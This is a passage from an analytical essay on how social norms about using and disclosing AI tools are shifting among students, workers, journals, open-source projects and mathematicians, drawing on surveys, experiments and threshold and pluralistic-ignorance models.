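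Students also enforce the stigma they fear. One admitted silently judging classmates who used ChatGPT, and for that reason wouldn't use it in front of strangers. Another described a class that shamed its teacher for getting ideas from AI. If everyone hides their own AI use and criticizes it in others, students may overestimate how much their peers disapprove of AI and underestimate how much they use it.

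Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention*, surveyed 1,346 Chinese students about similar fears. Students with a stronger fear of negative judgment were more inclined to hide AI use (standardized coefficient 0.38). That fear was more strongly associated with perceived risk (0.34) and stigma (0.29) than with unclear policy (0.18). The survey measured intentions at one time, so it can't establish that fear causes concealment. But its results, and the shame some American students felt about using AI that their courses allowed, suggest that clearer rules would remove only part of the motive for hiding it.

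In *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026), the same researchers surveyed 546 students and interviewed 22 of them. One student worried that a teacher might assume AI had written the whole assignment when it had only helped with ideas. Another expected that a teacher who learned of the AI use would "check your assignment more carefully". A third student would disclose grammar checks but hesitate if AI had contributed more to the writing. If many students think this way, teachers will hear mostly about minor uses of AI.

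Adults have similar worries. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would admit AI use only if they could explain how limited it had been, and others feared that a label alone would suggest they had done no work. Explaining may not help much, because in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even disclosing AI proofreading reduced trust.

For workers, a bad impression can also cost income. Freelancers depend on public reviews and platform ratings to get their next job. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this may give them a particular reason to hide AI use, because admitting it could lower a client's trust and opinion of the work. Employees may also worry about looking replaceable. An analyst who tells her manager that AI now does most of her weekly report can't take the information back, and she can't know beforehand whether the manager will praise her efficiency, give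 her more reports or question why the company needs an analyst.

### Is the penalty shrinking?

The strongest evidence that the penalty for using AI can disappear comes from software engineering. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers reviewing identical code rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. But *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among adopters).

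Butler and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Microsoft in autumn 2025, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. Each of the 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and AI use. Disclosing AI use lowered the author's competence rating by only 0.07 standard deviations, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The engineers did rate code lower when it was labeled as a junior author's, so they did not ignore all the labels. However, some may have missed the AI disclosure because it was an unhighlighted part of a short message about the code.

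The two results fit together well. About 41% of engineers at the first company had adopted AI. If adopters impose a penalty of 0.02 and non-adopters impose 0.46, the average should be 0.41 × 0.02 + 0.59 × 0.46, or about 0.28, close to the observed 0.31. With 90% adopters, the average would fall to about 0.06. That projection assumes that people who start using AI because everyone else does will judge it as kindly as the early adopters, who may have liked it from the start.

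Schilke and Reimann, however, found that the penalty was smaller among people who viewed technology favorably but did not disappear, even among frequent AI users. A person's workplace may also affect the penalty. In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian asked 961 American office workers to judge a colleague from an email summarizing a business proposal. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if a note disclosed AI use. Saying that AI had helped the team, rather than saved the colleague time, reduced the penalty, but saying nothing about AI still led to more favorable judgments.

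Participants who said their workplaces celebrated AI use saw colleagues who disclosed it as hardly any lazier. Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces, so this doesn't prove that a company can remove the penalty for disclosure by celebrating AI. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both describe their teams as enthusiastic and judge AI users kindly.

The penalty also depends on what AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) had six AI systems review 150 machine-learning papers, changing only the AI-use statements. None of the systems gave significantly lower ratings for AI help with writing, coding or research, but all gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Researchers who expect such reviewers may have little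 reason to hide light use, but they have some reason to describe heavy use as light.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that readers trusted news articles less after a detailed disclosure of AI use but not after a one-line disclosure, although about two-thirds said they preferred the detailed version. Editors may therefore lose trust by giving readers the detail they ask for.

### When it pays to overstate AI use

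In some workplaces, not using AI looks worse than using it. Atlassian found that where workers said their companies celebrated AI use, participants rated people who disclosed it as more efficient than people who said nothing. Molly Sands, who leads Atlassian's research team, said that in her part of the technology industry, people who don't use AI are the ones who have to explain themselves. In the model, *D* has become negative in these workplaces, so disclosure brings a reward and nobody gains by hiding AI use.

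The reward also gives people a reason to claim AI use that never happened. Suppose a manager praises employees for adopting AI, and an analyst who wrote a report herself says AI drafted it. This lie would be about as hard for the manager to detect as hidden AI use. If the company tracks how often people open its AI tool, the analyst can open it for tasks that don't need it. Neither Atlassian nor Butler and colleagues tested for false claims of AI use, so their experiments show the incentive but not how often people act on it.

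People may also hide AI's failures. One lecturer in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* wouldn't tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because those colleagues were "in love with AI". If others do the same, managers will hear more about AI's successes than its failures and may demand still more AI use.

Social desirability bias could therefore make surveys overstate AI use in some workplaces, though it probably makes them understate it among students. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 workers, 94% said they used AI at work and nearly 80% said they were fully open about it with managers and peers. Some may have exaggerated their AI use, their openness or both. Openness can also depend on the audience, since some people in the ownership study would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients. A consultant could exaggerate her AI use in a performance review and conceal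 it from her client.

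## How can a norm give way suddenly?

In the code-review experiments, engineers who used AI themselves hardly penalized colleagues for using it. If that holds elsewhere, each person who takes up AI makes using it a little safer for the next. A norm could then collapse within weeks even if few people have changed their minds about it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how such collapses happen, using riots as its main example.

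### Thresholds

A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must do something before that person will do it too. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so cautious people wait for a larger crowd than reckless people do.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. The two crowds differ by only one person, but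 a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

If students' use of AI depends on their classmates' in this way, two very similar classes could behave quite differently. Granovetter calculates how often this would happen to crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. The chance that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of zero is 0.99^100, or 37%. The chance that it contains exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1% is another 14%. Just over half of the crowds would therefore have at most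 one rioter, while some of the others would riot en masse. A teacher who finds many AI-written essays in one section of a course and almost none in another may wrongly conclude that the second section is more honest, when the difference is due to chance.

A person can have a low threshold for doing something they think is wrong. Granovetter's example comes from David Matza, who helped develop neutralization theory and later interviewed delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think it right to commit crimes and did not particularly want to, but none could admit this without losing status. They had low thresholds for stealing cars even though they believed in the rule against it. Similarly, a class in which everyone uses AI may be full of students who think they shouldn't.

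### Misjudging how many others use AI

Rioters can see how many others are rioting, but students and office workers mostly have to guess how many others use AI. In a hypothetical course, 10% of students use AI regardless of what others do. Another 30% will start once they believe that 15% of the course uses it, 30% more once they believe that 35% does, and the last 30% once they believe that 70% does.

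If everyone knows that 10% use AI, nobody else starts, because the next threshold is 15%. But if everyone believes that use is twice its true level, they think 20% use AI, so the next group joins and true use rises to 40%. They then think 80% use it, which is above both remaining thresholds, and soon everyone in the course does.

The false belief only has to last for the first step. Once 40% of students use AI, accurate beliefs would be enough to spread it to the rest, because the third group starts at 40% and brings the total to 70%, which is enough for the last group. Telling students the true rate would therefore protect the rule when 10% use AI, but would lead the remaining students to break it when 40% do.

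Hidden use can have the opposite effect. Suppose a very hard assignment has already pushed use to 40%, but students hide it so well that everyone believes the figure is half that, 20%. The other 60% of the course then keep doing their own work. Even if use somehow reached 70%, students would believe it was 35%, so the last group would still hold out and everyone would wrongly think that most students were following the rule.

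| What students believe | If 10% use AI | If 40% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true share | Stays at 10% | Stays at 40% |
| The true share | Stays at 10% | Rises to 70%, then 100% |
| Twice the true share | Rises to 40%, then 100% | Rises to 100% |

A norm that survives only because people hide their violations is fragile. If a leaked group chat showed that 40% of the students in this course used AI, the rest would start using it too, in two steps.

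Students' reports of their own AI use differ from what they say about their peers, and which row best describes real students depends partly on how we explain that gap. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* compares it to research on drinking, where students who think everyone else drinks heavily are more likely to drink heavily themselves, which makes the false belief partly true.

Real people also don't wait for an exact number of others to act first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early or dropping out. They began with groups of 100 whose thresholds put them on the edge between cascading and failing. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With a little randomness, practically all of them reached it within 25 steps, because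 people who joined early filled the gaps where a cascade would have stopped. Outcomes for groups of ten remained hard to predict.

In the invented course, a chance event can start a cascade. If the course has 20 students, two of them use AI regardless. If a third panics before a deadline and uses it too, the share reaches 15%, which is enough to start the cascade if the others hear about it. Such accidents have more chances to start a cascade in a large group, so a big lecture course may tip more predictably than a seminar.

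### Misjudging what others think

People can also be wrong about what others approve of. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think or do. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) traces the term to a 1931 book by Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Katz had found that most white college fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but consistently voted to keep them out. They mistakenly believed that most other members did not share their view.

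Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 study of drinking at Princeton is the best-known campus example. Students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student and their own friends were. They also overestimated how uniform their peers' opinions were. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) distinguishes this mistake about what other students approved of from any mistake about how much they drank. Over time, male students' own attitudes moved toward those they wrongly attributed to the average student.

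Such mistakes can survive even when people see each other every day. In Miller's example of a confusing lecture, each student keeps quiet for fear of asking a stupid question but assumes that the others are quiet because they understand. People know that their own behavior is partly an act but take the same behavior in others at face value. The most visible members of a group also tend to hold its most distinctive opinions, which makes those opinions seem more common than they are.

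With AI, pluralistic ignorance could either weaken a rule or preserve it. Students who joke about letting ChatGPT write their essays may each feel uneasy but think the others mean it. The rule that students write their own essays would then weaken even though most of them still supported it. In an office where everyone nods when the manager condemns AI, each employee may believe they are the only one who disagrees, and the rule against using it would persist after the staff had stopped supporting it.

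Miller thinks people are more likely to adopt a new norm that they wrongly believe others already hold than to return to an old one they have privately abandoned. If so, the students are more likely to start believing their own jokes than the office workers are to start agreeing with the manager. A survey taken after the students' attitudes had changed would show no misperception, because their false belief about each other would have become true.

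The office rule could collapse quickly if someone took an anonymous poll. Miller quotes a 1938 account by Katz and Richard Schanck of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. The ban's supporters had tried to suppress opinion polls, and when polls showed how unpopular it was, it collapsed "like a punctured balloon". This account is a little too simple, since the Depression had also made governments eager to tax alcohol. But people who dislike a rule can all learn at once from a poll that others dislike it too.

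### How misperceptions form and fade

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model of how these mistakes develop while an old norm competes with a new one. Each person has a private attitude *y*, from −1 (fully for the old norm) to 1 (fully for the new one), and a belief *ỹ* about the average attitude of everyone else. They choose an action *x*, which is 1 if they support the new norm, −1 if they support the old one and 0 if they stay silent. They pick the action with the highest payoff:

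*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

Here *b* is the practical benefit of the new norm, and *c* is what a person loses by taking any public position. The last two terms are the rewards people get for acting in line with their own attitude and with what they think others want, weighted by *k*₁ and *k*₂.

Suppose the old norm is that employees write their own reports, and the new one lets AI write them. Let *b* and *c* both be 0.2, as in the researchers' illustrated simulations, and let *k*₁ and *k*₂ both be 0.5, an invented value. An employee mildly favors AI reports (*y* = 0.4) but thinks her colleagues oppose them (*ỹ* = −0.6). Supporting AI would give her 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Defending the old rule would give her −0.3, and silence gives her 0, so she says nothing. If she thought her colleagues were neutral, supporting AI would give her 0.2 and she would speak up.

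After each round, people adjust their attitudes and their beliefs about others. Someone who changes her mind but not her behavior gives her colleagues no sign of it, so beliefs about private attitudes tend to lag behind the attitudes themselves. The resulting misperception grows, peaks and then shrinks as visible behavior catches up. This can happen even if nobody lies or stays silent. The misperception peaks early and sharply in "loose" cultures, which tolerate people who deviate, but develops more slowly and lasts longer in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms.

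If the model is right, two surveys of the same workplace could produce different results on whether employees misjudge each other's opinions of AI, because one was taken near the peak of misjudgment and the other later. The time needed between the surveys depends on how often people decide whether to use AI. Five hundred steps of the model would take 50 days at ten decisions a day, and nearly ten years at one decision a week.

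Gavrilets and colleagues haven't yet fitted the model to data. The model also leaves out the behavior that matters most here, which is defending the old rule in a meeting and breaking it alone at a desk. People in the model can stay silent or act against their own opinions, but everyone knows the average of what the others do. If people could hide what they do, misperceptions would presumably last longer, because a change in behavior would no longer reveal a change of mind.

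### How large a minority does it take?

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established convention. The researchers recruited ten groups of 20 people and paid them to agree on a linguistic norm, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. People met in changing pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began pushing a different one and never gave in. The researchers varied the size of this minority and found that smaller minorities failed, but those that reached about 25% of the group consistently overturned the convention.

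A tipping point of 25% is surprising, because a person who switches when only a quarter of the group uses the new name will usually fail to match their partner. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* notes that standard economic theory would put the tipping point at 51%. It could be lower because people judge by recent experience. Suppose everyone remembers their last five partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 25% of the group always uses the new name, about one in ten of the other members will by chance have met at least three people using it. Those members switch, which raises the total to 33%. More people then meet mostly users of the new name, and the total climbs to 40%, 49%, 61% and eventually 100%. If the minority is only 15%, the same process stalls at about 20%. With longer memories, the minority would have to be larger, so the tipping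 point is not 25% for every group.

A name for a face is also much easier to change than a moral rule. Centola's participants had only one reason to prefer one name to another, which was that they earned money by matching their partners. A student who thinks it dishonest to submit an AI-written essay has a reason to refuse even if all her classmates do it. The participants also saw immediately what each partner had chosen, whereas AI use is usually hidden.

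But breaking a rule against AI saves an evening's work, while abandoning an agreed name has no such benefit, so students don't need a committed minority to persuade them to break the rule. The experiment may be more relevant to the opposite change, in which students who insist on doing their own work try to persuade a class that relies on AI to stop. They would be asking other students to give up something valuable, so a quarter of the class would probably not be enough.

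*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) says that a lack of experimental data has made it hard to predict when a society will reach a tipping point. There is even less evidence for predicting tipping points in AI use.

### Peers and supervisors

A cascade requires people to respond to how many others use AI. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) tested one part of this in *Would I regret being different?* by asking 245 people in the UK to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. Each participant read about either their colleagues or their superior, who usually asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for advice. Participants then read that they had chosen one of these two sources and that the client was disappointed with the report, and they rated how much they regretted the choice.

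Where asking the analyst was the norm, people who had used AI reported 1.14 points more regret on a five-point scale than people who had asked the analyst. Where using AI was the norm, the difference was about 0.62 points. Whether the norm came from colleagues or a superior made no statistically significant difference.

The result fits the idea that employees should need less persuading to use AI as it becomes more common, because they expect less regret. But participants didn't choose whether to use AI, so the experiment measured only how they felt about a failure. Kornowicz and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment that comes closer to measuring that choice, in which seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

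Readers can also easily infer too much from the finding about superiors, because the story described what the superior did but not whether the superior approved of others doing it. In a real office, an employee who sees the boss paste a report from a chatbot also learns that the person who could punish her for doing the same probably won't. That could lower thresholds across a whole team at once, which one colleague's example would not do.

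### Small steps without harm

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more gradual mechanism in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle breakup that killed all seven crew members. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers came to accept some of it. When a later flight showed slightly worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She stressed that each decision was reasonable by the standards these people held at the time, so they were not knowingly breaking rules.

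A lawyer might go through the same steps with AI. She first has it correct her grammar, then draft a paragraph that she checks line by line. When she keeps finding no errors, she begins to skim, and a year later she files a whole brief it drafted after checking only the citations she doesn't recognize. Each step goes only a little further than the last, and nothing has gone wrong.

A run of good results is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare. Suppose each unchecked brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case that the court notices. About two in three lawyers (0.98^20 ≈ 67%) would file 20 such briefs without incident, and could conclude from experience that checking was unnecessary.

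This mechanism doesn't require anyone to know what others are doing, although new employees may learn the lowered standard from their colleagues. It probably threatens the responsibility rule most, because a person can check less and less while still sincerely promising to answer for the result. If this mechanism is at work, people should become stricter again after a visible failure, as a lawyer would after a judge fined her. Students may never get such a warning, because an essay can get a good grade even if the student learned nothing from it.

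A rapid rise in AI use doesn't by itself show which mechanism, if any, is at work. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street all open their umbrellas at once because it has started to rain, with little influence on one another. Many people may likewise have taken up AI because a useful tool appeared. In that case, use should rise at about the same time in most classes and offices. In a cascade, use should rise sharply in some groups but barely in similar ones, and it should spread among people who know about each other's use. Normalization should show up in one person's records over time, as the AI's share of each document grows and the time spent checking it shrinks.

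Gradual erosion can also trigger a sudden collapse. In the hypothetical course, the rule was stable when 10% of students used AI regardless of what their classmates did and everyone knew the true figure. If small, harmless steps lead another 5% of students to do the same, use reaches 15% and the remaining students follow.

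## How fast have these norms changed since 2022?

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has surveyed UK undergraduates about generative AI three times since ChatGPT appeared. It asks students what they have used AI for in assessed work and which uses they consider acceptable, so the surveys track both what students do and what they believe about the do-it-yourself rule. It doesn't ask whether they told their teachers, so the surveys provide little evidence about the disclosure rule.

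### British students' habits and opinions

By November 2023, 53% of 1,250 students surveyed had used generative AI to help with assessed work (Freeman, 2024, *Provide or punish?*). The figure rose to 88% a year later (Freeman, 2025, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*) and 94% in December 2025 (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*). Much of this use is asking a chatbot to explain a concept, which breaks few rules. But the share of students who had put unedited AI text into assessed work, which breaks the do-it-yourself rule unless the assignment allows it, also rose across the three surveys, from 3% to 8% to 12%.

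The table shows the six uses that appeared in all three surveys, labeled by year of publication.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it: 2024, 2025, 2026 | Call it acceptable: 2024, 2025, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain concepts | 36%, 58%, 61% | 66%, 63%, 58% |
| Summarize an article | 24%, 47%, 49% | 53%, 57%, 50% |
| Suggest research ideas | 25%, 40%, 40% | 54%, 50%, 46% |
| Include AI text after editing it oneself | 13%, 25%, 25% | 17%, 25%, 23% |
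| Include AI text after editing it with a digital tool | 5%, 18%, 17% | 7%, 21%, 22% |
| Include AI text unedited | 3%, 8%, 12% | 3%, 6%, 15% |

Stephenson and Armstrong report that the average gap between use and approval shrank from 16 percentage points in 2024 to 6 in 2025 and 4 in 2026. In 2024, more students approved of most of these uses than had tried them, so more permissive attitudes would have widened the gap. It could only shrink if more students used AI or fewer approved of it.

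Nearly all of the change was in use, which rose from 18% to 33% to 34% when averaged over the six rows. Approval went from 33% to 37% to 36%. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that the ordinary delay in adopting a new technology explains this. Many students in the first survey had opinions about AI tools they had not yet used.

However, the averages combine two different trends. In the top three rows, where AI helps a student study or prepare, average use rose from 28% to 50% while approval fell from 58% to 51%, so practice caught up with attitudes that were already permissive. In the bottom three rows, where AI text ends up in the assignment, use rose from 7% to 18% and approval from 9% to 20%. Students did become more accepting of the uses that come closest to having AI do the work.

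Students may have started submitting unedited AI text before they came to approve of it. In 2025, 8% had submitted it but only 6% considered it acceptable, so at least 2% had done something they didn't approve of. A year later approval had risen to 15%, above the share who had submitted it. We would expect this pattern if people first excused the practice and later came to see it as acceptable. But HEPI surveyed different students each year, so its results can't show that anyone changed their mind.

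### How far to trust the series

HEPI used the university admissions service UCAS for its first survey and the polling company Savanta for the other two. The biggest changes in the table happened in the year between the first and second surveys, so the switch may explain some of them. For example, the share of students who considered none of the listed uses acceptable fell from 15% in the first survey to 5% in the second and 4% in the third.

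HEPI also added answers to the list, such as using AI to structure one's thoughts (2025) and to search the internet (2026). A longer list gives students more chances to tick at least one box, which pushes up the headline figures of 88% and 94%. It doesn't directly affect the six rows in the table. Kortext, which sponsors the surveys, sells AI study tools, though the surveys also report many findings that would not help sell them.

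A subtler problem is that HEPI asks whether students have *ever* used AI in each way. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the first survey and three years old at the third, so students had more time to try it. Suppose 53% of the remaining non-users took up AI each year. The share who had ever used it would rise from 53% to 78% to 90% without any increase in the rate of uptake. New students also replace those who graduate, which would slow the rise. The actual figures of 88% and 94% are somewhat higher, but they are compatible with a steady spread and don't require a sudden collapse in norms.

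The same calculation for unedited text gives 3%, 6% and 9%, while the surveys found 3%, 8% and 12%. So students do seem to have become quicker to try using unedited text, although these numbers are small.

Students also see their universities as less opposed to AI. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share who said a ban or official discouragement made them less likely to use AI fell from 31% to 21%, and the share put off by the risk of being accused of cheating fell from 53% to 42%. The share who felt their university encouraged AI use rose from 28% to 36%.

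Only 14% of students said they were more likely to use AI because other students did, about the same as the year before. Far more mentioned saving time or improving their work. If these answers are accurate, most students took up AI because it was useful rather than because their classmates had made it normal. But people often fail to notice how much others influence them, and a student who no longer worries about being accused may have relaxed partly because other students use AI too.

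### Do students cheat more than they used to?

HEPI's series begins after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether AI added to cheating or replaced older kinds of cheating. American surveys confirm the rise in use. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. In a survey from autumn 2025, 54% said they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, but that question covered all chatbots, not only ChatGPT.

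The claim that overall cheating has not risen comes mainly from surveys of American high school students that began before ChatGPT. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared students' answers from before and after ChatGPT's release. For years, 60% to 70% of students had admitted to at least one kind of cheating in the previous month, and the figure was about the same in 2023.

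This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not immediately turn honest students into cheats. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because only a small minority of teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. The measure also counts only how many students cheat, so it would not change if a student who had copied a friend's worksheet once began having a chatbot do every assignment.

Misconduct records from British universities suggest that AI has partly replaced older ways of cheating. According to figures that The Guardian collected from universities in 2025, proven cases of cheating with AI rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, while proven plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 to 15.2. A student who would once have copied from a website can now have a chatbot write something that matches no source. Universities have long had software that finds copied passages, but AI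 use is much harder to prove, so actual cheating could have risen even though the combined rate of proven cases barely changed.

In the ALEKS mathematics records, college students sped up on problems they could paste into a chatbot, which also suggests that delegation to AI has risen. The share of students who cheat at all may have stayed about the same, at least through 2023, but the amount of work they hand over has probably grown.

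### Journals, employers and software projects

Written rules can change quickly. The journal *Science* changed its policy on AI-generated text twice in 2023. In January, its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced that authors could not use text generated by ChatGPT and that the journal would treat violations as scientific misconduct. Ten months later, *Science* began to allow AI-generated text if authors disclosed it and described how they had used the tool. AI still could not be listed as an author, and the human authors remained accountable for accuracy.

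Authors were much slower than editors to adopt disclosure, and He and Bu found hardly any declarations. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported the suggestion that authors were embarrassed to admit using AI. Editors could not enforce the disclosure rule, just as they had been unable to enforce the ban it replaced.

Some employers went from restricting AI to providing it, and others began to require it. JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in February 2023. By August 2024, CNBC reported, the bank had given more than 60,000 employees an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected everyone to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted to hire had to show why AI couldn't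 do the job.

According to press reports at the time, JPMorgan's restriction was part of its normal controls on outside software, so the change there should not be read as the collapse of a do-it-yourself rule. A bank that worries about its data leaking to another company has no objection to employees using AI to write memos, and it can lift the restriction once it has a tool it trusts. Shopify's policy does reverse the do-it-yourself rule, because its employees have to justify doing work without AI.

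Workplace use of AI grew more slowly than these announcements might suggest. Gallup found that the share of American employees who used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 40% in 2025.

Open-source software projects, which accept code from volunteers, have responded to AI tools in different ways. In April 2024 Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, said it would presume AI-generated code to be legally tainted and accept it only with written approval. The developers of Debian, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, debated a policy that spring but adopted none. In October 2025 Fedora, also a version of Linux, allowed AI-assisted contributions as long as contributors took responsibility for them and disclosed any significant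 use of AI.

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, banned AI-generated code in June 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly do so for the output of a model trained on code under many different licenses. They adopted the ban to protect the rule that contributors are responsible for what they submit. Fedora's developers also cared about responsibility but thought that a contributor could take it on for code that AI had helped to write. If courts settle who owns AI-generated code, QEMU's main reason for its ban could disappear, but Gentoo would still have two of the three reasons for its own ban.

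### Mathematics

Disclosure of AI use has grown much faster among mathematicians than among other scientists. In *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami (2026) found that 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before journal review) acknowledged AI use in April 2026, and 25% did by August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

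The mathematician Hendrik De Bie counted by hand. As De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, explains, he opened every new preprint in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory, from September 14 to 18. Of the 152 papers,

- 85 had no statement about AI,
- 6 stated that the authors had not used AI,
- 8 reported using AI only for things like language, typesetting or figures,
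- 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself.

Altogether, 61 papers (40%) acknowledged some AI use. If none of the 85 papers without a statement used AI, the true rate is 40%. If their authors used it as often as those who made a statement, the true rate is 91% (61 of 67). The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because authors who didn't use AI have the least reason to write a statement. De Bie also thinks the reported figures are too low.

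AI use and honesty about it probably both rose, and these numbers can't separate the two. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI models gained the ability to do mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour. Mathematicians therefore had far more to disclose in August than in April. De Bie found that 37% of papers in one of his two fields and 33% in the other reported using AI for the mathematics. These similar rates fit Weber's picture of people responding separately to the same cause, as when they open umbrellas because it is raining, better than a cascade, which should reach some groups long before others, though two fields are too few to say much more.

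Mathematicians could have kept quiet about using AI, as most authors in other sciences apparently did. They may have disclosed it because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it, and other mathematicians can check it. An author who admits that AI found the key step loses some credit, but the admission gives readers less reason to doubt the result than it would in a field where they must trust the author's data or judgment.

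Mathematicians also press each other to disclose AI use. De Bie wrote individually to every paper's authors, about 300 people, and asked them to add a statement if they had none. He had received 33 replies when he published his count. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, and some refused to name the model they had used. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures. He begins with his own, in which he lists the tasks he gave a model and says that he wrote all of the text himself. Written rules are following. De Bie reports that Springer told his journal's editorial board that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

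De Bie also asks authors who used no AI to say so, because AI use is becoming the norm. In 2022, a reader would have assumed that a human found the proof. If De Bie is right, readers will soon believe this only if authors tell them.

The do-it-yourself rule in mathematics was mostly an assumption. Nobody needed to forbid delegating research to a machine, because no machine could do it unaided. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not a paper's main theorem. He still holds himself to something like the responsibility rule. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find the mistake in it and then reads it critically himself, because agreement between models doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

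Other mathematicians object to this trend. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in August 2026 in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching pledge from OpenAI. Several thousand people signed an open letter against it, worried that it would produce a flood of poor mathematics and that AI companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates. About 2,000 people applied to take part or to judge. As the organizers and their critics began talks, OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and soon afterwards Anthropic and the organizers agreed to part ways. By late September the two sides had reached a compromise that puts less emphasis on proving a theorem first and more on understanding it. Teams would look for new proofs of old results,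 and some would have two months to revise and write up their work with mentors.

### Who gets the credit for a proof?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026, has been endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and signed by thousands of mathematicians. It describes mathematical results as belonging to specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. It warns that AI models often draw on published work without citing it properly. Its advice to researchers, as *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* summarizes it, includes disclosing the use of tools, retaining responsibility for correctness and affirming "the humanity of authorship". It also advises them to consider carefully which tools to use, but does not tell them to prove their theorems themselves.

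According to *Quick clarification on authorship*, several mathematicians did not sign the declaration because they believe an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The essay replies that reserving authorship for humans is a political position, and that nobody should expect to deduce it from an abstract definition of an author.

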